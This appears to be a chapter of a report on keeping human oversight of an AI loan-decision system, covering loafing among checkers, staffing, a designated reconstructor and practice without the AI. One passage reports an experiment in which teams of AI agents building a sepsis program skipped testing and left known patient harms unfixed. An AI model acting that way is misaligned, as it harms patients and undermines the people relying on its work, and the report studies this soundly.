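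The lender's checks would usually happen one after the other. *Lean back or lean in?* (Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch, 2023) describes an earlier experiment by Cymek and Manzey in which two people inspected chemical products in sequence. When the first inspector made almost no mistakes, the second gradually checked less often and missed more of the remaining defects than someone inspecting alone. The same could happen to an underwriter who reviews a long run of good decisions.

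In their own study, Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch replaced the first inspector with a robot. They asked students to look for defects in 320 pictures of circuit boards. Half worked alone, and half received boards on which a robot had apparently marked the defects. The marks were perfect for the first three-quarters of the session, but then the robot missed five defects. Among the 42 students they analyzed, those working alone found 4.2 of the five on average, and those working after the robot found 3.3.

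The two groups looked at almost the same area of each board, spent about the same time on it and reported similar effort. The researchers suggest that students working after the robot searched as before but paid less attention to what they saw. The evidence for a difference is fairly weak, because the reported p-value of 0.029 appears to come from a one-sided test, and a two-sided test would give about 0.07. In Robohub's *Do humans get lazier when robots help with tasks*, Onnasch says the loss tends to be much greater in long, routine shifts with little feedback. Cymek says researchers still need to test their assumptions with skilled workers in real workplaces.

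If the students looked without taking in what was in front of them, the lender can't judge a check by how long an underwriter had the file open. It would learn more by mixing in a few refusals it already knows are wrong and telling each underwriter which ones they missed.

### When more people make things worse

Most of these experiments used pairs, so they don't show what happens with five or ten checkers. Sagan filled the gap with a hypothetical example in which one guard is 75% effective and each additional guard lowers every guard's effectiveness by 15 percentage points. *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job* (Bunn, 2004), a reply to Sagan, instead multiplies every guard's effectiveness by 0.85 for each additional guard, or by 0.95 if loafing is mild. Putting these individual figures into the formula for the probability that at least one guard succeeds gives the following results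 for the whole force.

| Guards | Each loses 15 points per extra guard | Multiply by 0.85 | Multiply by 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | 84% | 87% | 92% |
| 3 | 83% | 90% | 97% |
| 4 | 76% | 92% | 98% |
| 5 | 56% | 92% | 99% |
| 6 | 0% | 91% | 99% |

Sagan's version peaks at two guards and collapses at six. Bunn finds this implausible, since many sites employ far more guards than that and the people who run them evidently don't think individual effort falls to zero. This is only moderate evidence, because those people could be making the mistake Sagan describes. Bunn also points out that having colleagues can raise effort. Guards who would run from a fight they expected to lose may stay if they have enough colleagues with them. An underwriter might also be more willing to overrule the AI when a colleague agrees. Bunn knew of no public data that could establish the shape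 of the curve and proposed collecting some from security exercises.

Ghaffarzadegan (2008), in *How a System Backfires*, simulated a growing security force and found support for two of Sagan's three mechanisms. A simulation can show that the reasoning is consistent but can't replace the missing data.

An economic model helps explain why adding people to a team could either reduce or increase the number of errors it misses. In *Redundancy and Reliability* (Cheng, 2005), every member suffers the same penalty if an error gets past all of them, but each bears the burden of their own effort. When someone joins, the others' work matters less, so each member checks less carefully. The net effect depends on how much extra effort it takes to be more careful. If halving your own chance of missing an error always takes the same extra effort, the reduced care exactly offsets the benefit of the extra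 checker, and ten people miss as many errors as one. Adding people helps if each further halving takes more effort than the last, and does harm if it takes less.

Checking a loan is probably in the favorable category, because an underwriter can catch obvious mistakes in a few minutes but might need days to find the last few. The members in Cheng's model also care only about a penalty they all share, whereas the Berlin experiments suggest that people work harder when they expect someone to notice their own results. Loafing is therefore a good reason to give checkers individual feedback, but not to have only one checker.

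### Covering a seat around the clock

Some teams need somebody on duty at all hours, which takes about five people for each position. A year has 8,760 hours, and someone who works 40 hours a week for 44 weeks, with the other eight weeks going to holidays, sickness and training, covers 1,760 of them.

Those five people can keep one person on duty at all times, but without a backup. If the person on duty at three in the morning can't handle a case, the other four can help only if somebody can reach them. Keeping two people on duty at all times takes ten.

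A manager may try to cover the same hours with only three people. Bunn warns that this can leave guards overtired and lower their morale, and cites interviews suggesting that it happened at some American nuclear plants after 2001.

The lender doesn't need anyone on duty overnight. Disputed refusals can wait for office hours, but frozen loan money is more urgent. If the lender promised to review suspected fraud from eight to six every day, it would need 3,650 hours of cover a year, or slightly more than two people's working time. The staff could do other work while on duty, but they couldn't all take leave at the same time.

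### A number for the lending team

Three people should be able to judge the lender's hard cases, and two should be able to do each of the other steps. With 0.7 for each person, three judges give a 97.3% chance that at least one can take a case on a given day, and the third can break a tie between the other two. A fourth would add less than two points and would take practice away from the rest. If 24 applicants a year dispute a refusal on a hard question, three people get eight of these cases each and six people get only four. (How much skill each person must hold is a separate question, which only testing can answer.)

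The three would be the two senior underwriters and the long-serving loan officer who spotted the insurance payment. Only one of them can do the whole job today, so the lender would need to train the other two. The data analyst and the systems specialist could learn each other's steps. A senior underwriter who hasn't worked on the case could stand in for the manager. That makes six people out of twelve.

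A reconstruction needs every step, so the team's chance of completing one is the product of its chances of covering each step. With three judges, two people for the technical steps and two who can reverse a decision, the team has a roughly 81% chance (0.973 × 0.91 × 0.91) of being able to complete a reconstruction on a given day. Adding a fourth judge would raise this only to 82%, while adding a third person for the technical steps would raise it to 86%.

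Waiting helps more than either. Suppose the 0.7 combines a 78% chance that someone is at work and free with a 90% chance that they can do the job. If the complaint can wait until everyone is back, only the 90% matters, and the team's chance rises to about 98%. A frozen loan can't wait, but releasing it doesn't require anyone to rerun the model. If the lender let any of the three judges release the money, instead of sending each case to the manager or a deputy, the chance of a same-day answer would rise from 89% to 97%. But no second person would check the decision before the money goes out.

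All these figures assume that people fail for unrelated reasons, so the lender has to look for any reasons its three judges might fail together.

| What the judges share | How it could defeat all three | How to separate them |
|---|---|---|
| The AI's paragraph of reasons | They look only where it points | At least one starts from the bank statements and the insurer's letter |
| A way of doing the sum | They repeat the same slip | One adds up monthly totals, and another works through individual payments |
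| Training as underwriters | They read accounts in the same way and miss the same signs | Include the loan officer, who learned about businesses by talking to shopkeepers |
| An unwritten reading of the 1.25 rule | They all leave out income that the rule's author meant to include | Ask the author, or have the compliance officer settle the meaning in writing |
| One records system | An outage or a dispute with the supplier locks them out | Keep copies of the files, and of old model versions if the contract allows, somewhere else |
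| A long break from unaided work | They have all lost the same skill | Give each of them cases to decide without the AI throughout the year |

The shared reading of the 1.25 rule deserves the most attention because more time and care won't correct it, and the three may take their agreement as proof that they are right.

Most complaints will need only one named judge, as long as the others can step in when that person is away or somebody disputes the answer. When two judges look at the same case, each should write down a conclusion before seeing the other's, and each should later hear what they personally got right and missed.

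## Naming a person whose job is to reconstruct

Three people at the lender will learn to judge hard cases, but nobody yet has the job of taking a complaint like the bakery's from start to finish. Somebody has to get the right model version from the systems specialist, have the data analyst rerun it, press the supplier to explain its codes and decide whether the whole account is coherent. A designated reconstructor is a named person whose job includes this work and who has the time and authority for it. Gaube and colleagues argue that an organization has to assign people to oversight, train them and give them a place in its structure.

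American nuclear plants created a similar post more than forty years ago, and their regulator wrote down much of what went wrong with it.

### An engineer who doesn't run the reactor

In March 1979, a relief valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, and cooling water escaped. The operators mistakenly thought the reactor had too much water and cut back the emergency supply. Part of the core melted. Afterwards the NRC, the nuclear regulator, wanted each control room to have a shift technical advisor, who would work out what was happening to the plant while the operators ran it.

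The advisor needed an engineering degree or the equivalent, and training in how the plant behaves during accidents. The NRC wanted the advisor to assess accidents as they happened and study operating experience the rest of the time. The second task is close to reconstruction. The advisor had no power over the crew and could only advise the shift supervisor, who was free to ignore the advice or never ask for it.

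The NRC's *The Role of Shift Technical Advisors and Importance of Reporting Operational Events* (1981) told plants that crews were not routinely consulting their advisors about possible safety problems, and that many plants had not properly defined the advisor's role. Advisors were also taking on other duties. That spring Stephen Hanauer, who ran the NRC's human factors division, had to state that advisors should not serve on a plant's fire brigade, and he repeated this in a memo, Hanauer (1981), *Staffing of Fire Brigade*.

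### Inside the crew or outside it

By 1984 the NRC was planning to let plants merge the advisor's post with a senior operator's. Its outside advisers, the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, endorsed the option but disagreed about whether merging was wise. *ACRS Comments on the Final Policy Statement on Engineering Expertise on Shift* (1984) includes their separate opinions.

Jesse Ebersole opposed the merger. He accepted that some of the new advisors were so inexperienced that they might do more harm than good, but he thought a crew needed a third party who saw things differently. He believed such a person in the cockpit would have prevented an airliner from crashing into a bridge in Washington. David Ward thought an extra engineer in an emergency would be a "back-seat driver". He wanted shift supervisors to have engineering degrees, so that the person who understood the plant also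 had the authority to act, and a group of engineers on call to provide deeper technical help.

When the NRC's staff checked Ebersole's example, the crash investigator told them that a third crew member would not have prevented the accident, and a presidential task force had found no safety reason to add one to new jets. This refutes the example but not quite his argument, since an advisor, unlike an extra pilot, is useful partly because they don't share the crew's work. In its reply, the NRC (1984) conceded that someone in a merged post would find it harder to keep a different perspective, but it expected the crew to accept advice more readily from a person who also knew how to operate the plant.

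The policy that followed in 1985 allowed a plant to have either a dedicated advisor or, preferably, a senior operator who would switch to advising when something went wrong.

### What happened on shift

Both sides had identified a real problem. *Collateral Duties of Shift Engineer (Shift Technical Adviser) as Fire Brigade Leader* (Partlow, 1992) enclosed the results of an NRC survey from the previous year, which found 32 reactors with merged posts and 79 with dedicated advisors. At 20 of the 79, the advisor was on call and spent much of the time outside the control room. Some were on call for 24 hours and slept at the plant. They generally had ten minutes to reach the control room once an emergency began, and would then have had to find out the plant's state before they could help. Many plants trained advisors separately from their crews, and at several, staff seemed to have little confidence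 in the advisors.

Merging the posts also left the crew short an operator just as its workload jumped, because the senior operator became the advisor. The NRC's *Preliminary Special Study Report on Human Performance in Operating Events* (1992) describes this happening at the Dresden plant in Illinois, where the supervisor who normally directed the control room was also its advisor. When the trouble started, a colleague took over directing the control room and was soon overloaded. The supervisor then spent much of his time telephoning people outside the plant to notify them, so for much of the event he was neither directing nor advising.

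Plants also kept giving the advisor other work. When lightning cut the power and ordinary phones at the Yankee-Rowe plant in 1991, the shift supervisor waited until the reactor was stable, then sent the advisor to another part of the site to phone the plant manager. Vermont Yankee planned to have its advisor lead the fire brigade. Partlow told the company that the two duties were incompatible, because a fire could cause the kind of accident the advisor was there to assess. Hanauer had taken the same view eleven years earlier. The NRC still let the company continue while reviewing its policy.

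A dedicated advisor didn't guarantee a good response. At Fort Calhoun in Nebraska, a valve stuck open in 1992, much as one had at Three Mile Island. The crew had a dedicated advisor and another person just for notifications, had practiced its emergency roles in a simulator, and diagnosed the fault quickly. Crystal River in Florida also had a dedicated advisor, but in 1991 its operators saw the reactor's pressure falling, did not know why, and blocked the automatic emergency systems for about six minutes without a supervisor's approval. Managers who happened to be there for the reactor's startup pointed out the mistake. The emergency was also declared late, although the advisor and the managers were present.

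The NRC analysts sorted 16 such events by how well the crew had done. They found organizational problems, which include badly designed advisor posts, in six of the ten less successful events and none of the six more successful ones. This is limited evidence that the post's design matters, because faulty procedures separated the groups even more sharply, appearing in all ten less successful events and none of the others. The analysts also knew how each event had ended when they classified its causes. They described the analysis as "essentially our expert opinion" and warned that they hadn't chosen the events at random. Since every plant had to provide an advisor's expertise in some form, they had no plants without it for comparison, so the record shows how the post can fail but not how many accidents it has prevented.

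The NRC warned plants again in 1993 about advisors distracted by other duties. In an industry survey, every company that replied judged its own staffing adequate. According to the NRC's *Nuclear Power Plant Shift Staffing*, the agency eventually closed the matter without new requirements because it had too little evidence to justify them.

Some of these problems matter less in an office. An underwriter who has a week to answer the bakery's complaint has time to spend the first hour reading the file. The problem with confidence would still arise, though. A loan officer who has dealt with a customer for years may not listen to a reviewer who has never met a customer.

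### What banks mean by effective challenge

Large banks have a related post, the model validator, who tests a statistical model before the bank relies on it and again while it is in use. The current American guidance on this work is *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (Guynn, 2026), which the Federal Reserve issued jointly with two other bank regulators on April 17, 2026. It replaced the 2011 guidance known as SR 11-7, which the regulators have rescinded (FDIC, *Agencies Revise the Interagency Model Risk Management Guidance*, 2026).

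The new guidance keeps the idea of "effective challenge", which means critical analysis by experts who know enough to criticize the model, are independent enough to stay objective, and have enough standing in the organization to get things changed. By these criteria, the dedicated nuclear advisors were independent but often lacked standing. Merging the posts gave advisors standing but left them too busy to use it.

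Validators check whether a model's design makes sense, compare its predictions with actual outcomes, and monitor whether it is getting worse. A validator could do all this well for the lending AI, and find that it predicts defaults accurately, without ever opening the bakery's file. The lender would still need someone to reconstruct individual refusals. That person could also help the validator a good deal, since a misread insurance payment in one file may come from a fault in the model.

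The guidance also covers models that a bank buys. Suppliers may withhold their code, but under the guidance the bank should still understand the model's design, the data behind it and how well it performs.

The guidance has a limited scope. Guynn expects it to matter most to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and regulators won't criticize a bank merely for departing from it, although they can act if poor control of its models leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law. The guidance excludes software that only follows fixed rules, so Michigan's MiDAS would not have counted as a model. It also excludes generative AI, which writes text, and agentic AI, which carries out tasks by itself, so even at a large bank it would not cover an AI that writes the reasons for a refusal. KPMG (2026) reported in April that the regulators planned to ask for information about such systems.

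The guidance reflects the regulators' informed judgment, drawn from supervising banks and from industry comments, and gives no measurements of how much damage validators prevent. It does offer small organizations some relief by saying that the quality of validation depends on the rigor of the review rather than on how departments are organized.

### The shuttle engineers who could say no

NASA tried to solve the standing problem by giving its engineers formal power. The space shuttle Columbia broke up on its return to Earth in February 2003, killing all seven astronauts. Foam had struck the wing during launch. Engineers wanted pictures of the wing in orbit to assess the damage, but couldn't get managers to request them.

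The accident board found that the managers who controlled the shuttle's technical requirements also had to keep the program on schedule and within budget. It recommended an independent technical authority, paid for by NASA headquarters, with no responsibility for cost or schedule. Only this authority could grant a waiver, which is permission to fly without meeting a requirement, and it would also decide what counted as an anomaly. The second power mattered because managers had grown used to foam coming off on earlier flights.

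NASA set up the authority under its chief engineer and appointed individual engineers to make decisions for particular systems. In 2006 it replaced that arrangement with one that worked through the engineering departments of its field centers. The engineers would still not answer to a project's manager on technical questions, but they would be closer to the work.

The system had an important test that summer, when the chief engineer and the head of safety both recommended against launching the shuttle Discovery in July because foam could still break off. They did not try to block the launch, since the crew could shelter in the space station if the shuttle was damaged. NASA's administrator, Michael Griffin, decided to go ahead, and Discovery returned safely. The outcome of one flight can't show whether he was right to accept the risk. But unlike before the loss of Columbia, the objections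 reached the person making the decision, who had to overrule them openly and answer for the result.

### Naming a lead in a team of AI agents

All of this evidence comes from experience and expert judgment. The closest thing to a controlled test of naming someone is an experiment in which the team members were AI agents. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) had agents build a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and cost no more than $1,000 per patient on average. It couldn't do both, so the agents had to decide how many missed patients to accept.

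In some runs one agent did all the work, and in others a manager agent divided it among eight coder agents. The researchers ran each arrangement about 30 times with each of five Claude models. With the most capable model, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the teams' programs than for the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points for two other models and 5 points or less for the remaining two.

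In the teams using the most capable model, agents were less likely to try the finished program on patient data, and less likely to fix it when they saw it miss patients. Telling every coder that they were personally responsible for safety did not close the gap, and neither did having agents review one another's work or pass their concerns to the manager. Naming one coder as safety lead, responsible for the whole program and free to change any part of it, helped more. The results were best when the manager also wrote down the safety goals for everyone.

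The table gives the average gain over an ordinary team. The last column shows how much of that gain remains after the researchers adjusted for whether anyone had tested the program, noticed the harm and tried to fix it.

| Arrangement | Gain in share of sepsis cases caught | Gain remaining |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 24 points | 4 points |
| Safety lead | 26 points | 6 points |
| Written safety goals | 15 points | 14 points |
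| Safety lead and written goals | 32 points | 12 points |

The lead seems to have helped mainly by making sure someone tested the program and acted on the result, while the written goals seem to have made the coders more cautious in their own parts. The evidence for this explanation is weaker than the evidence that the lead helped, because the researchers controlled which teams had a lead but not which teams tested. They also relied on another AI to label each agent's actions from its records. The lead's effect was uneven on two of the five models, and on a second task, writing a program that recommends news articles, a lead without written goals did not help consistently.

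The result carries over to people only in part. A lead agent runs on the same model as its teammates, so it is as capable as they are. A human lead may be out of practice, or reluctant to upset the manager, while an agent doesn't lose skill through lack of practice and has no career to protect when it changes a colleague's work. The experiment supports giving one person responsibility for the whole decision, with the power to correct other people's parts of it. This fits the Berlin findings on social loafing, in which people checked more carefully when they expected feedback on their own work. But the experiment can't show that a named person would still be any good at the job after three years.

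Srinivasan and colleagues recorded whether any agent in a team had tested the program, so it is unclear from their figures whether the other seven coders checked less once the team had a lead.

### Setting up the post at the lender

The obvious candidate at the lender is the senior underwriter who knew how to interpret the insurer's letter. She would manage every disputed case and answer for the result. The analyst would still rerun the model, and the other two judges would decide some of the hard questions so that they stay in practice too.

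The post can be part-time. Suppose the lender has 24 hard disputes a year and each takes her two days, for a total of 48 days. If she also decides one old application a week without the AI, at half a day each over 44 weeks, that adds 22 days. The total is 70 days, roughly a third of a working year of about 220 days. A full-time reconstructor would have the other two-thirds free, and the manager would soon fill that time with other work, as the nuclear plants did.

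If the post is part-time, the lender can set aside fixed days for it, but it should also decide in advance which of the person's two duties comes first when both are urgent. At the nuclear plants, one event often created both demands at once, and an AI failure could do the same here. The lender would want its best underwriter to decide new loans by hand and also to find out which recent decisions had been wrong. It would make sense to leave the new loans to the other senior underwriter and the two long-serving loan officers for the first few days.

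Someone from outside the team, such as an auditor or a consultant, would find it easier to criticize the manager. But an outsider wouldn't know the customers or the records as well, and the loan officers might not trust an outsider's judgment. In a team of twelve, an insider is probably the better choice, as long as she doesn't reconstruct any decision she took part in and can send her findings to the manager's boss without asking permission.

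She will need standing access to the original documents, the logs and the old model versions, as well as the right to question the supplier directly. If she has to ask the manager each time, the manager can end an awkward inquiry by being slow to reply.

Her power to stop work can be limited. She could hold any decision letter and pause a whole type of decision, such as every refusal that involves an insurance payment, for two working days. The manager would then have to extend or lift the pause and give reasons in writing. A mistaken pause would delay a few loans by two days, which is less harmful than sending out more refusals that the lender may have to reverse. The manager would keep the power to reverse decisions and to switch off the AI. If the manager rejected her conclusion about the bakery, the file would show who had decided and why.

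She can practice more easily than the nuclear advisors could, because they might wait years for a real emergency, while the lender's files are full of old decisions. If few customers complain, she can reconstruct refusals that nobody disputed and approvals that ended in default.

Colleagues of the person named to reconstruct decisions may stop trying to understand the AI because they know she does, and this may be the hardest problem to prevent. Transactive memory works this way, and it is efficient until she leaves. None of the nuclear, banking or shuttle evidence measures the size of this effect. A simple precaution is to have the loan officer who handled an application write down, before passing on the complaint, which fact they think decided the outcome. After reconstructing the decision, she tells them whether they were right. In the bakery's case, an officer who wrote "weak cash flow"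 would learn that $12,000 from an insurer decided the outcome.

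## Rotating people through the work

If one person at the lender reconstructs every disputed decision, the team depends on her staying. Scheduled rotation spreads the skill by moving people through posts, or between AI-assisted and unaided work. People practice different skills in each kind of rotation, so a manager should choose the kind that builds the skill the team is short of.

### Posts, unaided work and on-call duty

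Rotation between posts gives someone a colleague's job for a while. The lender's data analyst might spend a month retrieving old model versions while the systems specialist reruns them. Each would learn to understand the other's records and spot the other's mistakes, which helps with explaining past decisions. Rotation does little for unaided skill if the AI also does the work in the new post. For example, a loan officer who moves to the complaints desk and passes on the AI's reasons there gets no practice judging loans.

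In rotation between AI-assisted and unaided work, people keep their own jobs but do some cases without the AI. They practice judging cases, and also doing the work if they handle a case from start to finish. They learn almost nothing about logs and model versions.

On-call duty means taking a turn as the person who responds when something goes wrong. The lender's three judges of hard cases could take weekly turns reviewing loans that the AI has frozen on suspicion of fraud. Whoever is on duty has to find the records, weigh the evidence and decide whether to release the money. This is good practice, but some judges may miss out by chance. If three frozen loans need review in a quarter, and each is equally likely to go to any judge, a given judge has about a 30% chance of getting none (⅔ × ⅔ × ⅔).

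| Rotation | Explaining a past decision | Checking a decision | Doing the work without the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between posts | Yes, for the records each post handles | Only if people in the new post judge cases themselves | Only if people in the new post work without the AI |
| Between AI-assisted and unaided work | Very little | Yes | Yes, if people take cases from start to finish |
| On-call duty | Yes, when incidents happen | Yes, when incidents happen | Only during an outage |

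### Aircraft carriers full of newcomers

US Navy aircraft carriers still work even though the Navy rotates almost everyone. *The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization* (Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts, 1987) reports observations aboard two carriers under four captains. Nearly the whole crew changed about every 40 months, and half the officers left each year. Newcomers took over critical jobs even in the middle of a deployment.

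The researchers noticed three things that preserved knowledge as people rotated. Chief petty officers, who had long service in one specialty, moved among similar ships. Many officers had served on other carriers, though in other jobs. And because people left a few at a time, the crew was never entirely new. Training also never stopped. A typical lieutenant commander was learning his present job, teaching his juniors and preparing for his next post at the same time.

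Many of the crew on an aircraft carrier knew jobs besides their own. To stop a landing aircraft, sailors set four engines by hand for its weight and speed, while as many as a dozen people around the ship listened for a wrong setting. After 250,000 such landings on the *Enterprise*, which required about a million settings, there was no record of an aircraft lost to a setting error. Rochlin and colleagues credit the repeated checks and the crew's familiarity with one another's jobs.

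They also think turnover itself helped, by spreading good ideas between ships and keeping people from becoming complacent. That is harder to establish, because they had no carriers with stable crews for comparison, and the navy's discipline and constant training could explain much of the record.

Turnover also caused problems. Most officers became proficient, able to recognize a situation and act without working through every step, but they moved on before reaching the expertise of a chief who had done the same work for years. The navy often lost individuals' improvements before anyone could build on them. Ships also needed time to train, and when the navy shortened one carrier's preparation by two weeks to save money, the risks to people and equipment were visibly higher.

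The lender can't copy the navy directly. A sailor who rotated into a new job on a carrier did that job, often by hand, but a loan officer who rotates may find the AI already doing the new job. The navy also had a pool of chiefs. The lender has only one capable underwriter, and moving that person to compliance for a year would leave nobody to teach the others.

### Learning a teammate's job

Psychologists have tested a smaller version of this idea, cross-training, in which team members learn one another's jobs. *The impact of cross-training and workload on team functioning* (Cannon-Bowers, Salas and colleagues, 1998) reports an experiment that gave 40 three-person teams a simulated radar task, following up a 1996 experiment by Volpe and colleagues. Teams whose members had rotated through the positions knew more about one another's jobs, but this mattered only when the workload was high. That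 suits the lender fairly well, because it would rely on cross-training mostly during an outage or a rush of complaints.

How much cross-training a team needs is less clear. *The impact of cross-training on team effectiveness* (Marks, Sabella and colleagues, 2002) reports two experiments, with 45 and 49 teams. Cross-training made members' ideas of how they should work together more similar, and teams whose members had similar ideas performed better because they coordinated better. But the two experiments gave different results on how deep the training had to go. This matters because a team can spare someone for an hour to watch a colleague far more easily than for a month to do the colleague's job.

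People who understand a colleague's job don't necessarily step in to do it. Sabella (2000), in *The impact of cross-training on team processes and performance*, had 45 teams of psychology students fly simulated helicopter missions. (These may be the same 45 teams as in the first of the two experiments above.) Cross-training gave teams a more accurate picture of their work. Teams whose members backed one another up more performed better, but the accuracy of a team's picture did not predict how much its members did this. The lender's analyst and systems specialist should therefore carry out each other's steps on real files instead of only hearing them described.

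In *Cross-training in virtual teams*, Pryor found that cross-training had no effect on performance, although it did affect the teams' transactive memory. Pryor suspected that the training was too weak or overloaded people with information.

Disrupting how teams coordinate during training may prepare them for surprises better than cross-training does. In *Training adaptive teams* (2010), 26 teams flew nine simulated drone missions, three of which tested how they coped with something new. Some teams had cross-trained, some had learned a standard procedure, and some had trained while the experimenters disrupted how they usually coordinated. The disrupted teams did significantly better than the others on two of the three test missions. The cross-trained teams had the highest average on the third, and the teams that had learned the procedure adapted worst.

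*Testing Three Team Training Strategies in Intact Teams* (Salas, Nichols and Driskell, 2007) pooled earlier studies and similarly found that team training improved performance by a small to moderate amount, with practice in coordinating and adapting contributing more than cross-training. The lender could apply this by running a practice reconstruction without the analyst, or without the log, so that the others have to find another way to work out what the AI did.

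All these teams were learning a new simulated task. None of the experiments measured whether people could recover a skill after years of leaving it to automation, which is the senior underwriters' problem.

### When only some of the team changes

Rotation can also damage transactive memory, because colleagues may go on relying on what the last person in a post knew. Lewis, Belliveau and colleagues (2007), in *Group cognition, membership change, and performance*, tested groups before and after a change of members. According to Kush's summary in *The Influence of Communication Networks and Turnover on Transactive Memory Systems* (2016), groups in which one member changed and most stayed did worse than both groups that had stayed together and groups of complete strangers. Lewis and colleagues suggested that this happened because the remaining members expected the newcomer to fill the old member's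 role and went on dividing the work as before.

That is awkward for rotation, because teams usually rotate one person at a time, and the carriers appeared to benefit from doing so. But Kush did not find the same harm in an experiment where 68 three-person groups built electronic circuits. He trained some groups to know one another's strengths well, and later replaced a member in some groups. Overall, replacing a member did not weaken transactive memory. Groups that knew one another's strengths poorly suffered unless they reassigned roles after the newcomer arrived. Groups with a stronger transactive memory were less affected.

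In a further experiment, Kush, Linda Argote and Brandy Aven found that the effect of replacing a member depended on how the group communicated. They had 109 four-person groups solve problems by text message, and in half the groups they replaced a randomly chosen member midway. *The Effects of Communication Networks and Turnover on Transactive Memory* reports that the change hurt groups in which everybody could message everybody. Groups that sent everything through one central person did better after a change, apparently because everyone, including the newcomer, knew whom to talk to. When membership stayed the same, the groups in which everybody could message everybody did better.

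The members of these groups had known one another only briefly, and the newcomers were strangers. Colleagues who swap posts within a team of twelve should cause less disruption. It still makes sense to send questions through the designated reconstructor for the first few weeks after a swap, and to find out what the new person can do before assigning them any steps. A systems specialist who takes over from the analyst may not know how to rerun the model with one input changed, and the team should find that out before the next complaint arrives.

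### Taking turns without the AI

Alternating between AI-assisted and unaided work is the most direct way to maintain unaided skill, but few studies have tried it for long enough to be useful. *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck* (2026) recommends alternating cycles and stresses that unaided practice needs feedback, but does not test such a program.

*The enrichment paradox* (2026) simulated 100 workers who had an AI but were required to do a fixed share of their tasks without it. Their eventual capability was 37% higher than in the simulation's baseline when the share was 10%, 92% higher at 20%, 163% higher at 30% and 232% higher at 40%. The paper concludes that each additional 10 percentage points adds more benefit than the last, but in its own figures the step from 30% to 40% adds slightly less than the step from 20% to 30%. The percentages are large partly because the baseline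 was so low. They follow from the model's assumptions about how people learn and forget, so a manager can't use them to decide how much practice to require.

Engineers have also studied "adaptive automation", which hands a task back to people from time to time. *Triggering adaptive automation in naval command and control* cites such research as evidence that this maintains skills that would otherwise fade. But in *Effects of adaptive task allocation on monitoring of automated systems*, people monitored an automated engine display for only three half-hour sessions, and one group took the task back for ten minutes in the middle. A 90-minute experiment can't show whether people keep a skill for a year, though it may show whether they stay alert.

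The evidence on how to space practice is better. Arthur, Day and colleagues (2007), in *Decay, Transfer, and the Reacquisition of a Complex Skill*, trained 192 people for about 17 hours on a simulation of naval command, then kept them away from it for eight weeks. Those whose training was spread out retained more than those who trained in concentrated blocks. Because the study spaced the original training rather than refreshers, it only indirectly supports spreading refresher cases through the year. People who watched videos of good and bad play during the break also adapted better to new demands afterwards. When watching was voluntary, whether people did it depended on motivation rather than ability, so if a lender makes practice optional, the least motivated staff will probably skip it.

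### How reactor operators and airline pilots stay current

Two American industries legally require people to have practiced a job recently in order to keep doing it. The Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 55.53 Conditions of licenses* requires a nuclear reactor operator to perform the job on at least seven 8-hour or five 12-hour shifts every calendar quarter. This totals 56 or 60 hours, about an eighth of a full-time worker's quarter. Before resuming the job, an operator who falls short must complete 40 hours of shift work in the same position under another operator's direction. Those hours must include a complete tour of the plant and all shift-handover procedures. The plant must also certify that the operator's qualifications are current.

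For airline pilots, the Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 121.439 Pilot qualification* requires three takeoffs and landings within the preceding 90 days, in the same type of aircraft or an approved simulator. A pilot who lapses has to make three more while a check pilot observes, including a takeoff with a simulated failure of the most critical engine and an instrument approach to the lowest limits the airline may use. The check pilot can ask for extra maneuvers before certifying the pilot as proficient. According to Flying's *Comparing Currency*, airlines routinely use the simulator to restore a lapsed pilot's landing practice.

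Under both rules, even people with 30 years of experience need recent practice. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (Gan and Gan, 2026) describes a study of 126 randomly selected airline pilots that offers some support for this. Recent flying was a better predictor than total experience of how well the pilots flew a precision approach by hand. The study was observational, so part of the link could be that skilled pilots choose to fly by hand more often.

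Neither regulation explains where its number came from, and the numbers differ greatly. A reactor operator has to work for a week and a half each quarter, while a pilot could meet the requirement in an afternoon in a simulator. A lender can copy the structure of these rules but has to guess how much practice to require.

### A schedule for the lending team

Suppose a difficult old application takes half a day to decide without the AI, and an ordinary one takes two hours, or three for the newer loan officers. The table assumes a working year of 44 weeks, or 11 four-week months.

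| Who | Unaided work each month | Hours per case | Total hours a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Designated reconstructor | 4 difficult cases | 4 | 16 |
| Other senior underwriter | 4 difficult cases | 4 | 16 |
| Loan officer training as the third judge | 4 difficult cases | 4 | 16 |
| Other long-serving loan officer | 4 ordinary cases | 2 | 8 |
| Three newer loan officers | 6 ordinary cases each | 3 | 54 |
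| Whoever gives the newer officers feedback | 18 discussions | ½ | 9 |
| Data analyst and systems specialist | 1 case each, doing the other's steps | 2 | 4 |
| **Total** | | | **123** |

Over a year this comes to 1,353 hours, about three-quarters of one person's working time, or a little over 6% of the team's. The reconstructor's share is the weekly practice case already in her job. The manager could save about 31 hours a month by halving the newer officers' cases, but those officers would take longer to become useful in an outage. Working a full day each week without the AI, as in the simulation, would take each of the three judges 32 hours a month instead of 16.

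Most of the cases should be old ones with the AI's answer removed. That way nobody is denied a loan because of a wrong answer, and the manager can choose instructive cases. Gan and Gan cite research in medical education in which practice on simulators taught some skills better than ordinary clinical training. They caution that exercises may not cover the range of cases in routine work, so the lender should include some new applications too. The manager could settle any disagreement with the AI on those applications before a letter goes out.

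For each case, the person writes down a decision and the main reason for it, then sees the AI's decision and discusses any differences. If the lender approved the loan, the person can also see whether the borrower repaid it. They should do about one case a week rather than all of the quarter's cases in a quiet fortnight.

The three judges would each decide 11 difficult cases in a quarter. The lender could set the minimum at eight, so that a short illness doesn't count as a lapse. A judge who falls below eight would stop settling disputes alone until they had decided four difficult cases under a judge who is still current. At least one should depend on unusual evidence, like the bakery's insurance payment, and at least one should involve the latest version of the AI. The first requirement is borrowed from the rule that pilots must cope with a failed engine, and the second from the rule that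 reactor operators must tour a plant that may have changed. The returning judge would spend 16 hours on the four cases, and the supervising judge perhaps four.

The newer officers have no such duties to lose yet. If one of them falls short, the manager should find out why, since the most likely reason is that the manager gave them other work.

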